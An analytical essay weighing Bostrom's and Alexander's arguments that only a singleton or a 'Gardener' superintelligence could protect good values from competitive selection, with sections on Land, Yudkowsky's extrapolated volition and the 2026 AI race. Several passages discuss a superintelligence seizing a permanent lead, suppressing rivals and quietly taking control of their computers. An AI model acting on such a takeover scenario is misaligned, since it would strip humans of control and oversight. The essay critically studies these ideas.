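Even if experience did nothing useful, competition would remove it only if it made workers more expensive to run, though a tiny difference could be enough. Suppose uploads work for one day and are then replaced by fresh copies, and each day the ratio of unconscious to conscious workers rises by 1% because the unconscious ones are slightly cheaper. The unconscious workers would grow from 1% of the workforce to 99% in about two and a half years. If both kinds cost the same, their shares would change only by chance.

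Removing a workspace to reduce computation doesn't seem worthwhile. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of Claude's activity, though that is not an exact measure of the computation it uses, and removing it ruined the model's reasoning. But if experience contributes nothing, premise 3 becomes quite plausible, since designers in a competitive market would have good reason to leave it out.

Laws, customers or the uploads' own wish to stay conscious might prevent the change, which would make premise 4 false. But Schneider argues that a company whose robots turned out to be conscious could face accusations of slavery and perhaps a ban, so it has a reason to look for designs without consciousness. Even Alexander's Gardener, which could enforce a rule everywhere, would need the right theory of consciousness to know what to protect.

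Premise 2 is the most doubtful. The other premises depend on costs and rules that people could at least measure or change, but premise 2 depends on what experience is. If information becomes conscious by being shared, the experiments on Claude are evidence against the premise, but if Seth is right, they show only that a machine can share information equally well without feeling anything.

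## Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can steer evolution

Even if competition tends to eliminate consciousness, or play and love, people might be able to change the outcome. In the second half of his 2004 paper, Bostrom considers how. He assumes for the sake of argument that one of his two scenarios is the default, then rules out each response he considers except a singleton.

Two of the responses amount to giving up. One is that fitness-maximizers deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. But if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, and their victory still would not be good. The other is that the outcome is deplorable but the theory of evolution makes it inevitable. But the theory implies only that the types best suited to their surroundings multiply, and people can change the surroundings.

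But they would have to do it together, because agents who gave up their hobbies would outgrow those who kept them, as the firms without choirs did. Bostrom thinks a coordinated society could try either to stop fitness-maximizers from arising or to change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do well.

### Stopping harmful types from arising

The easy part of steering evolution is controlling random copying errors. An upload could check each copy against the original before running it, and parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations.

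But new types also arise without errors. Two harmless modules may behave unexpectedly when somebody connects them. A mind can change as it learns or adds to its abilities, or it can pick up an idea that makes it want only to multiply. To prevent this, a society might have to forbid experiments, self-improvement and social change. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it would be bad in itself.

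Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make as many copies as possible and gladly give up leisure to make more. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. A government could forbid them to copy themselves, but that would already change the fitness function. He keeps prevention as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

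### A tax on efficiency

Bostrom prefers to change the fitness function by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that stay whole. A ban on outsourcing would be the simplest way, but it would waste resources, because the scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. In the earlier example, outsourcing arithmetic saved an upload 3 units of computing power a day. With a tax of 2 units, that upload would still outsource, but one that saved only 1 unit would go back to doing its own sums.

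The invented figures below show what such a policy could do. Eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers each start with wealth of 100. Without the tax, the fitness-maximizers' wealth grows by 10% a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 6%. The tax moves 2 percentage points of growth from the fitness-maximizers to the eudaemonic agents, so both grow by 8%.

| After 100 years | Eudaemonic agents | Fitness-maximizers | Total |
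|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 34,000 | 1,378,000 | 1,412,000 |
| Tax and subsidy | 220,000 | 220,000 | 440,000 |

The tax makes the eudaemonic agents more than six times as rich as they would be without it, but makes society as a whole less than a third as rich. Bostrom could accept that trade, since his goal is for eudaemonic agents to own as much as possible, or at least to own something. He would not tax every agent that lacks consciousness or hobbies, because many would be harmless and some useful, as other species are to humans. Only those that reduce the room for eudaemonic agents are a danger.

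On these figures, the eudaemonic agents might not need a tax. If they invested their 100 in the fitness-maximizers' businesses for a century before spending any of it, they would have nearly 1.4 million. People already divide their money between investment and enjoyment, and nobody thinks the state must tax investment to make them enjoy themselves. Bostrom considers this objection and gives three reasons why a free market might still fail eudaemonic agents.

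Eudaemonic agents' property might not be safe. Powerful fitness-maximizers could seize it in a coup, take it bit by bit, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favor. The eudaemonic agents could steal too, but because they are less productive, they would probably lose more than they gained.

Their values might also change over time. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand turned into a fitness-maximizer each year and none turned back, 37% would remain after a thousand years and fewer than 1% after five thousand. Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before altering itself, an upload could give a trusted copy the authority to undo the change if the copy judged it a mistake.

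Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will hardly matter, so they all spend their money on something else. Of the three reasons, this is the least convincing when applied to agents who want to go on living good lives themselves, since people who like music pay for it without a public fund. It is more convincing when the lives are those of strangers in the far future.

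### Survival by alliance

Even if the worry about property is justified, the eudaemonic agents need not go extinct. In what he calls a "detour," Bostrom imagines a general war for resources and asks whether they would necessarily die out. Ecology suggests they would, because when two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually disappears.

But unlike plants and animals, advanced minds could negotiate. Each side in the war would want whatever allies it could get, so the war would probably not divide all the eudaemonic agents from all the rest. Advanced minds might also be able to make unbreakable promises by letting others scan their motives and then fixing those motives permanently. While the outcome was uncertain, rival coalitions would compete for uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents could demand lasting protection as a condition of joining. If their coalition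 won, it could not go back on the deal.

A weak party's support is valuable only in a close war, so eudaemonic agents who waited until they were poor might get no offer for their support. The war would also waste enormous resources, and Bostrom has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone.

The winning coalition would be a kind of singleton, because it would have no rivals left and its members could not leave. Bostrom concludes that creating a singleton without the war would take fewer resources and be less risky.

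### Selection between countries

So far the argument shows only that somebody has to collect the tax. Bostrom argues that this has to be a single power for the whole world because, if a local power controls evolution within its borders, selection starts again between that power and its neighbors.

Suppose the society in the table, with its total wealth of 200, is one country, and a neighboring country also starts with 200 but consists entirely of fitness-maximizers and has no such tax. The first country grows by 8% a year and the second by 10%. After a century the second is about 6.3 times as wealthy as the first, and after two centuries about 39 times. The tax has kept half of the first country's wealth in the hands of eudaemonic agents, but that country now holds only a small share of the world's wealth.

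Bostrom expects a country with such a subsidy to be marginalized or destroyed unless it gives up the policy. A government that foresaw this might cut the subsidy long before the country was in any danger. The only exception would be a policy that also made the country as productive as possible. A singleton has no rivals, so it could accept slower growth forever without being overtaken.

The arithmetic supports the claim that a country which protects eudaemonic agents will fall behind, but it does not show that those agents will lose what they have. In the illustration, the country ends the century 2,200 times richer than it began. Its eudaemonic members suffer only if the neighbor uses its greater wealth to attack, or if their share of the world matters as well as the amount they own, as Bostrom thinks it does. Also, neither country could grow by 8% or 10% a year indefinitely. Once there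 were no resources left to claim, their relative sizes would stop changing, and a small country that could defend itself might survive. The case for a singleton therefore depends partly on whether defense is easier than attack, which the paper hardly discusses.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom gives his full definition in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note from 2006. The single agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

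A singleton could be, for example, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or an upload that improved itself until it ruled the world. It need not be oppressive or even noticeable. Bostrom describes a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people to pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and meddlesome like a large human bureaucracy.

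An ordinary treaty does not meet the definition. Countries that sign arms control treaties usually keep the right to withdraw, and no treaty office can tax them. A treaty that created a common army, collected taxes and stopped anyone from leaving would qualify, but most people would call it a government.

Bostrom also considers a stranger candidate, a moral code that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once it has enough followers, outsiders gain by joining, as long as the followers can tell who really obeys. Such a code could steer evolution if, for example, it required followers to stop trading with fitness-maximizers, and losing that trade did the fitness-maximizers real damage. But a general rule to be kind and honest would not be enough, because it would not specify how to divide up a galaxy.

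He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same values. This is doubtful, because people can want the same thing and still fail to get it. The million people in his own example all want eudaemonic agents to survive, but each leaves the necessary sacrifice to the others. Shared values would help only if they included a willingness to make that sacrifice.

A dominant country, or hegemon, usually isn't a singleton either. After the Cold War, the United States had by far the strongest armed forces, but it could not tax China and did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. To become a singleton, a hegemon would need a lead that no rival could ever close.

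### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

According to Bostrom, the essential property shared by all singletons is the ability to solve global coordination problems. His examples of these problems include arms races, a wasteful race to colonize space, and harmful evolution. His claim that only a singleton can control evolution is therefore nearly true by definition. If a loose network of agreements reliably controlled evolution, he could call the network a singleton.

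Looser definitions of a singleton make this worse. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent." Humanity could do that for a century and then stop, whereas Bostrom's singleton must be able to defeat any threat to its position.

Bostrom's conclusion implies that well-run countries cannot save eudaemonic agents by acting separately, and that an arrangement which any powerful member can leave will not last. Either claim could be false. For example, eudaemonic agents might compete as well as anyone else and so need no protection. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one kind of singleton to another, so someone who accepts every step could still choose a world republic or a moral code over a superintelligence.

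The broad definition also obscures a problem with space colonization. A singleton could not easily police its colonists across cosmic distances, and a colony that broke away could restart the competition. In a footnote, Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law to pass this desire on. As technology improved, the laws would require increasingly strict checks, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

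This looks like the strategy Bostrom has already rejected, since it relies on preventing unwanted types from arising. It may be more feasible here, because the singleton would have to preserve only one desire and could delay colonization until it knew how to do that. But the probability that a new colony rebels would have to fall quickly. If the number of new colonies doubled every generation while the risk from each one halved, the expected number of rebel colonies per generation would stay constant.

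### Bostrom's own doubts

Bostrom's argument is conditional, and he weighs it against the risk that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. In the note on singletons, he explains why this would be worse than an ordinary tyranny. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, other countries overtake it. Its people can emigrate, foreign ideas can get in, and its neighbors' success can inspire reform. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Competition penalizes countries both for protecting art and for governing badly, and a singleton would remove both penalties. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

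He adds that a singleton might be inefficient, and that trying to create one by force could start a war. He still expects one to form eventually, mainly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make some kinds harder to establish. The trend is weaker evidence than it seems, because every step so far has left several rivals at the top. The United Nations, which he cites as an early attempt at limited world government, had 51 members when it began and now has 193.

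### From world government to shareholders

Fifteen years after the evolution paper, Bostrom (2019) made a new case for global power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, based on the danger of sudden destruction instead of slow selection. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that would by default devastate civilization, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and batteries.

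This paper also argues by elimination. Changing what people want would not be enough, because a single person might be able to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Other black balls would be more like the polluted lake, where each person gains a little by doing something that is disastrous if enough others do it. He suspects that a gain of less than 1% of income could tempt half the world.

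The two remaining remedies are to give governments the power to stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, and to give some global authority the power to stop governments. Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a "freedom tag," a necklace of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while software watched for suspicious behavior. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

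The authority he has in mind would be narrower than a singleton as he first defined it. It would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but could let countries disagree about nearly everything else, presumably including taxes. In theory, a superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough for this, but not for steering evolution, which requires a tax every year. Bostrom also says that a world government would be a single point of failure, and he gives no overall verdict on whether to build one. But he argues that waiting for a clear warning may be too late, since nuclear weapons remained despite decades of fear during the Cold War.

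His more recent writing puts more weight on the risks of global control. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he warns that AI could soon make it possible to enforce one worldview everywhere and forever, by censoring dissent and detecting disloyal thoughts. He also worries that institutions able to police AI worldwide might permanently prevent superintelligence, which he would regard as a great loss.

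The draft also implies that a singleton on Earth would probably not be the highest power. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host" made up of far more powerful beings, such as alien civilizations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He suggests that a superintelligence built by humans should respect whatever norms these beings share rather than insist that human values prevail. This idea is very speculative, but it is very different from a plan to put one human-made power in charge of everything.

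Bostrom's practical proposal for who should control advanced AI is much more ordinary. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security, to companies that sell shares to people and governments around the world. Each company would follow rules set by the country where it is based. Bostrom argues that a project run by the American government would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. On the forum LessWrong, he called the idea "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction. A defender of the proposal wrote in the discussion of the paper that it would give both the company and its host government a veto.

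The paper takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several. If there are several, Bostrom notes, a company that refuses to sell a harmful product may lose the business to a competitor, which is the problem that led him to the singleton. Governments might instead help one company gain a large lead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. If that company built a superintelligence, it could become a singleton with millions of shareholders. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that people will have better advice by then about what should replace it.

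*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about when to build superintelligence. Bostrom points out that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could move AI development into the military and concentrate power there. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it leaves out most of what made the evolutionary scenarios so terrible, the loss of good lives that would otherwise have come later. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyze the question from the wider perspective that includes those lives too, but might never do so.

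None of this amounts to a retraction, and in August 2026 Bostrom's home page still listed the evolution paper, with a summary saying that global coordination would be the only possible remedy under certain conditions. He seems to still hold that conditional claim but to have lost whatever enthusiasm he had for building a singleton soon. His current proposals would spread power among shareholders, companies and governments for now, and leave the question of a singleton to people who know more.

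## Alexander's argument for a Gardener superintelligence

In 2014, Alexander looked for somebody who could end multipolar traps and found fault with every candidate except a superintelligence. He expected people to hand supreme power to some machine "in the very near future", whether they meant to or not, and he wanted that machine to share their values. He wrote as if there were no time to leave the question of a singleton to people who know more, as Bostrom would now do.

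### Traps and gardens

Nobody inside a multipolar trap can fix it alone, but Alexander points out that the solution is usually obvious from above, which he calls the god's-eye view. Anyone with that view can see that every fish farm should run a filter and every country should disband its army. "The opposite of a trap is a garden," he writes. A garden has a single gardener with both the god's-eye view and the power to act on it, who decides where everything goes and removes whatever doesn't fit.

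Gardeners with limited power are common. A mob boss who threatens to shoot informers has solved the prisoner's dilemma for his gang, and a government with a monopoly on force saves its citizens from arms races with each other. But gardeners grow what they like and pull up the rest, so whether people benefit from living under one depends on what that gardener wants.

### Governments and kings

The obvious gardener is a government, and Alexander grants that governments solve many traps. But they are full of people competing for votes, jobs and status. An official who tries to end corporate welfare may lose donors to a rival who promises to keep it. So a government can solve the fish farmers' trap and still be caught in one itself. The same is true of churches, schools and any other institution that people set up to control competition. The United States tries to get around this with a constitution,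 several levels of government and branches that check each other, which Alexander regards as useful hacks.

Alexander says Saudi Arabia simply puts one man in charge. An absolute monarch doesn't have to win elections or seek promotion, so Alexander calls him an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who sets everybody else's incentives and has none of his own. The drawback is that the country then depends on one man's whims. Alexander considers Caesars Palace, the Las Vegas casino, a crazy waste of resources, but he notes that the emperor Caligula wasn't a wise planner either. He sees a trade-off, since strong central authority risks producing a dictator like Stalin, but a country with little of it will fall into every multipolar trap. He doesn't claim to know the right balance.

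Several readers of the essay objected that no such monarch has ever existed. A king needs generals, officials and tax collectors, and any of them might help to replace him. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler has to keep a group of supporters happy, and that a dictator's group is only smaller than a democratic leader's. When only a few hundred people matter, it is cheaper to bribe them than to build good schools for everyone. If they are right, bad dictators such as Stalin are often a product of their incentives and not simply of bad luck.

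A king also has to compete with other kings. Even if no incentive at home stopped him from spending his whole army budget on music, he might then lose his country to a neighbor.

These objections rule out monarchy as a remedy, but they help Alexander's case for a machine. A superintelligence could do the work of an army, tax office and civil service itself, so it would have no supporters to bribe and would be the first ruler to fit his description of a monarch.

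### A wall around one society

Alexander next considers a society that protects itself from competition and leaves the rest of the world alone. The idea came from Warg Franklin, a blogger in neoreaction, a small online movement that rejected democracy and equality. Franklin divided "Gnon", Land's name for natural law, into the four forces of capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the success of ideas that spread well, whether or not they are true). He thought these forces had made civilization strong but would destroy it if nobody restrained them. He therefore wanted a strictly ordered society, with a rational theocracy and a conservative patriarchy, to "capture" Gnon and use the four forces for human purposes.

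Alexander says he may agree with this analysis more than he has ever agreed with anyone about anything, but he still thinks the plan fails. Even if the walled society keeps out dangerous ideas, makes markets serve people and bans research on bioweapons and strong AI, the societies outside do none of this. They can still send in diseases, propaganda, cheap goods and armies, or cause a disaster that kills everyone. The walled society can lose to them, drop its own restrictions to compete, or spend more and more on its wall.

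An invented example shows how the cost of a wall might grow. A walled society and its rival begin with equal output, but the walled society grows by 2% a year and the rival by 4%. The rival always spends 3% of its output on weapons. To match that amount, the walled society has to spend 3% of its own output at first, 21% after 100 years, 55% after 150 years and all of it after about 180 years. If defense costs only a tenth as much as attack, the walled society reaches that point after about 300 years.

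Japan tried something similar. Its rulers shut out nearly all foreigners in the 1630s, and the country stayed mostly at peace for over two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron with steam-powered warships arrived and demanded that it open its ports. Within a few decades Japan had railways, factories and a conscript army, and had joined the race. (The Amish may look like a counterexample, since they avoid much modern technology and their numbers are growing quickly, but they live behind the wall of the United States Army.)

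Japan's case also suggests that Alexander is too quick to say an isolated society is doomed, since two centuries of peace are worth having. But Japan's isolation lasted because the rest of the world was far away and changed slowly, and a society with superintelligent neighbors would have neither advantage.

### Obeying the forces that win

Land and a blogger called Hurlock concluded instead that people should stop resisting Gnon's power. In Alexander's summary, Land complains that modern societies feed people who could not survive on their own and help the poor to have more children, and that nature eventually punishes this with decline. Hurlock attacked Franklin's plan as naive rationalism. He defended spontaneous order, which arises when people adapt to one another without anyone designing the result, as is usually said of languages and market prices. On this view, anyone who tries to plan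 a whole society claims knowledge that nobody has, and people become free by accepting natural laws they cannot change.

Alexander takes part of this seriously. Societies that work leave descendants, as Britain left Canada and Australia, so existing customs have passed a kind of test. A random change to a working society will probably do harm, as a random change to a genome usually does. He calls this one of the strongest arguments for conservatism.

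Alexander answers that passing the test shows only that a custom helped a society survive. Some wasps paralyze caterpillars and lay eggs inside them, and the young eat the caterpillars alive. Evolution produced this behavior because it helps the wasps reproduce. If patriarchy made societies stronger by keeping women at home to bear soldiers, it would have spread in the same way, whatever it did to the women. People who care about the women then have to balance strength against their values. A society that gives up too much strength will not last, while one that gives up too much of its values becomes like Sparta.

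Alexander also doesn't think obeying Gnon would earn any reward. Land compares Gnon to the gods in a poem by Rudyard Kipling, who teach hard proverbs such as "If you don't work you die." Alexander points out that people who work also die. Complying with natural law may help a society survive for a while, but a process with no feelings cannot keep a bargain, and it may later destroy the people who obeyed it best.

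Alexander goes too far when he tells Hurlock that there is no spontaneous order. In his own example, a coffee plantation served its customers and workers without anyone planning it. He needs only the weaker claim that such order can disappear when circumstances change, and the example supports that.

### Land's case for intelligence as its own goal

Alexander says Land got 99.9% of the way to the truth but missed the orthogonality thesis. This is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only goal might be to make paperclips. Land had in fact argued against the thesis at length.

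The blogger Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage of Land's essay *Against Orthogonality*. Land begins with a point his opponents accept, that some goals, including staying alive, gathering resources and working efficiently, are useful for nearly any other goal. These are known as Omohundro drives, after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Land then claims that these drives are the only real purposes. In his view, whatever people now want for its own sake began as a means to something else and outgrew it, as friendship began as a help to survival. Intelligence is the most useful means of all, and Land thinks a mind that makes its own intelligence the goal will beat any mind that serves a goal from outside.

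Land supports this with a story about a pill. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he knows people would die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land asks whether people trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to what is right. He argues that anyone who refuses the pill chooses to stay stupid and will sooner or later lose to somebody who took it.

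Land would expect a garden to fail for the same reason. In another essay, *Hell-Baked*, he argues that "everything of value has been built in Hell", meaning that the long killing of the unfit produced every complex living thing, and that whoever escapes this process begins to degenerate. In his view, a Gardener that protected people from competition would remove the only thing that ever improved them. A Gardener that stuck to human values would also fall behind a mind that did not.

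Alexander's basic reply, that what wins need not be good, answers most of this. Pollack grants that human values may have started as tools for spreading genes, but sees no reason to return to that purpose. He argues that Land cannot know that there is no purpose beyond nature. If there is none, people may choose any goals they like, and Pollack chooses human happiness and harmony.

Land's pill also presents a false choice, because Gandhi could look for another pill with milder side effects, or first spend some years working out which changes to his values he would regret. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would not necessarily lose to its rivals either. Land's own account of the drives implies that it would have the same reasons as any other superintelligence to become more intelligent and gather resources. It might behave almost exactly like its rivals for a very long time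 and differ only in how it eventually used what it had gained.

Even someone who admires superior minds could leave human beings a small share of the universe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines people who think the best use of matter is to turn it all into pleasure. They could set aside the Milky Way for human beings, convert nearly everything else within reach, and lose hardly anything by their own standards. Alexander says that competition, which he personifies as Moloch, can't leave even this small share, just as the rats on the crowded island left no reserve for the artists among them.

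Land makes a better argument in *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, where he told Bauer and Tomažin (2017) that science and markets work because no political authority decides the results. Experiments eliminate bad theories, and customers eliminate bad products. He added that "local failures are great" because people can learn from them, while global failures are not. The point also applies to Alexander's Gardener, though Land was not discussing it. A power over the whole universe would have no competitors or outsiders to reveal its mistakes, and every failure would be global.

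The same argument counts against the future Land hopes for. If one intelligence improved itself faster than everyone else and absorbed the solar system, the fragmentation he praises would end, and nothing outside that intelligence would be left to test it.

### The premises behind the Gardener

Having rejected obedience, Alexander admits to Hurlock's charge that transhumanists want to rule the universe. He doesn't want the job himself, but he would like humans, or something that respects humans, to have it. He denies that this is arrogant. He thinks it is more arrogant to expect Moloch to care about people, bargain with them or stay outside a wall, and that removing Moloch is at least a strategy.

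His argument that this is possible takes little more than a paragraph, and he credits it to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It has four premises.

1. Self-improvement is fast. Once people build a machine that is smarter than they are, it can design a smarter one, which can do the same, until the process reaches the limits set by physics.
2. One system gets far ahead. The process is so quick that the first system finishes before any other has properly started.
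3. The lead is permanent. The leading system can suppress all competition, including competition for its own position.
4. The leading system can have human values.

Alexander writes that if several systems took off together, we would be "super-doomed", because the race would continue among competitors far more ruthless than companies or countries. If one system won but had the wrong values, it would destroy everything except what it was optimizing for. The argument for a Gardener requires all four premises, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

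#### Whether self-improvement would be fast

Alexander says that machines smarter than people will "by definition" be able to design machines smarter than themselves, but this isn't true by definition. A machine might be able to design something smarter than a human and still find it too hard to design something smarter than itself.

An older version of the argument makes the hidden assumption easier to see. In *Superintelligence*, a long review that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) quotes an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky, who later founded an institute for the safety of advanced AI, noted that computing speeds were doubling every two years. If computers then took over the research, the first doubling would take two years, but the researchers would now think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third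 six months and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. The table shows what happens if the work gets harder.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Unlimited growth within 4 years |
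| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Unlimited growth within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Growth slows down |

In reality, growth would stop at some physical limit. Whether it explodes before then depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and we can't settle that by reasoning about the word "smarter". Yudkowsky has since disowned parts of the essay.

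Goertzel himself expects the change to be quick. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a transformation of the world in 2045, and Goertzel thought the gap would be much shorter than sixteen years. Goertzel objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that terrible outcomes are possible and then talk as if they had shown them to be likely. Alexander's hope has the same weakness. He correctly writes that the speed of the process "makes it possible" for one system to end up far ahead, but he doesn't say how probable that is.

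#### Whether a lead would be decisive and permanent

A six-month lead over the next developer means very little when progress is slow, but it could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. If both developers' systems double in ability every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as good. If they double every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, and its system is about 67 million times as good.

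Even a large lead lets its holder control the world only if the holder uses it to stop rivals. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not use that monopoly to prevent the Soviet bomb, partly because doing so might have meant another world war. A superintelligence might stop its rivals without a war, for example by quietly taking control of their computers. But it would have to act while it was still ahead, and then keep watch everywhere forever.

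#### Whether the system could have human values

Goertzel writes that around 2000, enthusiasts at Yudkowsky's institute spoke as if Yudkowsky might personally solve this problem any day, but that over the following years he became more and more impressed by its difficulty. Someone has to specify exactly what human values are, and the machine then has to keep those values while it redesigns itself in ways no human can follow.

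Goertzel prefers a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who see intelligence as open-ended. In their theory, a growing mind reorganizes itself together with its surroundings and changes its aims, instead of maximizing a fixed reward. Goertzel finds this reassuring, because such a mind is unlikely to make paperclips forever. But it is a problem for the Gardener, because a mind that outgrows trivial goals might also outgrow human values.

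Alexander relies on one system pulling ahead quickly enough to end the competition before its rivals catch up. But the faster it pulls ahead, the less time people have to discover and correct slight errors in its values.

The argument's recommendation also depends on which premises are true. If a single system will take over whatever anyone does, Alexander is only asking people to take care over which values it has, not proposing to concentrate power. But if progress is slow enough for several systems to develop side by side, someone would have to create a Gardener deliberately, by holding back or defeating all the other systems. That is a much more dangerous project, and Alexander gives no separate argument for it.

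### A close race in 2026

So far the evidence does not favor a runaway winner. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have public models near the frontier, and the best openly available Chinese models are some months behind. AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research, so AI has begun to speed up its own development at several companies at about the same time. The first system that could help with AI research did not immediately leave the others behind. Developers buy similar chips, hire each other's staff and study each other's products, all of which keeps them close together.

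This does not show that the race will stay close. People still supervise the research, but a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI systems took over nearly all of it and progress sped up enough. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so an outsider may not know who is ahead. And a close race would not reassure Alexander, since he thought several superintelligences arriving together would leave everyone "super-doomed".

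### Yudkowsky's version

Alexander wants a Gardener that "optimizes for human values" but doesn't say whose values, or what to do when people disagree. Yudkowsky had already tried to answer both questions in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but a helpful friend who knew it was in box B would give him that one instead. Yudkowsky wants the first superintelligence to treat humanity the same way. It would extrapolate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed, which is what Yudkowsky means by "coherent". Where they conflicted, it would leave things alone, and it would listen more carefully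 for a "no" than for a "yes".

This offers Gandhi a way out of Land's dilemma. Before deciding whether to take the pill, he could ask a trustworthy machine what he would think of the change if he understood it. Yudkowsky agrees with Land that people's present values need not be final, but he wants the improved values to develop from the old ones.

Yudkowsky's machine might also govern less than Alexander's Gardener. It might find that people would not want a permanent ruler, and so set up something else and stop. Or it might enforce a few rules and otherwise let people run their own lives. Alexander's Gardener has to stay in charge because its purpose is to prevent competition from returning.

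The proposal depends heavily on the wishes agreeing. If a devout Muslim, a Danish atheist and a Chinese Confucian all knew more and thought faster, they might still want different worlds. They would probably all forbid torture, but a machine that enforced only what they agreed on might not stop a race to the bottom. Alexander might also dislike the result, since wiser people might give up his values, which he has called provincial and arbitrary.

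Yudkowsky defended the idea of a single power more directly in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), part of a long debate with Hanson. Hanson had warned that people who believe a race has only one winner will treat it as total war and refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky replied that a singleton need not be a victory of one side over another. If the machine followed the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, it would matter much less who built it, and people would have less reason to fight over control of it. He had given this as one of the aims of the 2004 proposal.

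This answer is good as long as the competitors believe it. A government cannot easily check a foreign company's promise to build a machine for all humanity, and if it doubts the promise, Hanson's warning applies in full.

### The Goddess of Everything Else

A year after the Moloch essay, Alexander published *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), a short story most of which needs no Gardener. The Goddess of Cancer fills the young Earth with cells and orders them to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. A second goddess tells them of beauty and knowledge. The cells are tempted but cannot disobey the first goddess, because the urge to multiply is part of their nature.

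So the Goddess of Everything Else shows the cells how to multiply better by joining together into bodies, which conquer more than cells that live alone. When the Goddess of Cancer sets the new animals against one another, the Goddess of Everything Else persuades them to form families and packs, which again helps them to win. Humans then go to war, and she teaches them that trade and learning bring more power than plunder. "Even multiplication itself when pursued with devotion will lead to my service," she tells them.

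The story almost reverses the essay's argument. In the essay, cancer is an example of competition destroying what it feeds on, and cooperation survives only until somebody finds an advantage in abandoning it. In the story, competition keeps producing cooperation because groups that cooperate win. Both accounts are true of the past. Bodies, packs and trading cities spread roughly as the story describes, and each brought new kinds of war.

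Alexander also hints at the gentler view near the end of the essay, where he introduces Elua, a god of love, art and "niceness, community, and civilization" borrowed from a series of fantasy novels. Elua looks helpless beside the other gods, yet he survives and his enemies keep having accidents. Alexander doesn't explain how Elua does this, but the story can be read to mean that kindness and curiosity were never just weaknesses and often made those who had them strong.

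If that were the whole answer, nobody would need to build a Gardener, but the story doesn't leave the last step to competition. At the end, the second goddess tells humans that they are no longer driven to multiply and conquer, and they travel among the stars to do everything else. This happens because she declares it, not because it gives them an advantage in war or trade, and nobody who still wants to multiply comes after them.

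## Whether good values can survive open competition

At the end of Alexander's story, people stop trying to win and nobody overtakes them. Without a goddess to arrange this, he and Bostrom both expect such people to lose to somebody who still wants to multiply. Their arguments depend on the assumption that caring about anything except winning is a permanent handicap. If it isn't, agents with good values could keep up with their competitors, and nobody would need a singleton or a Gardener to protect them from selection.

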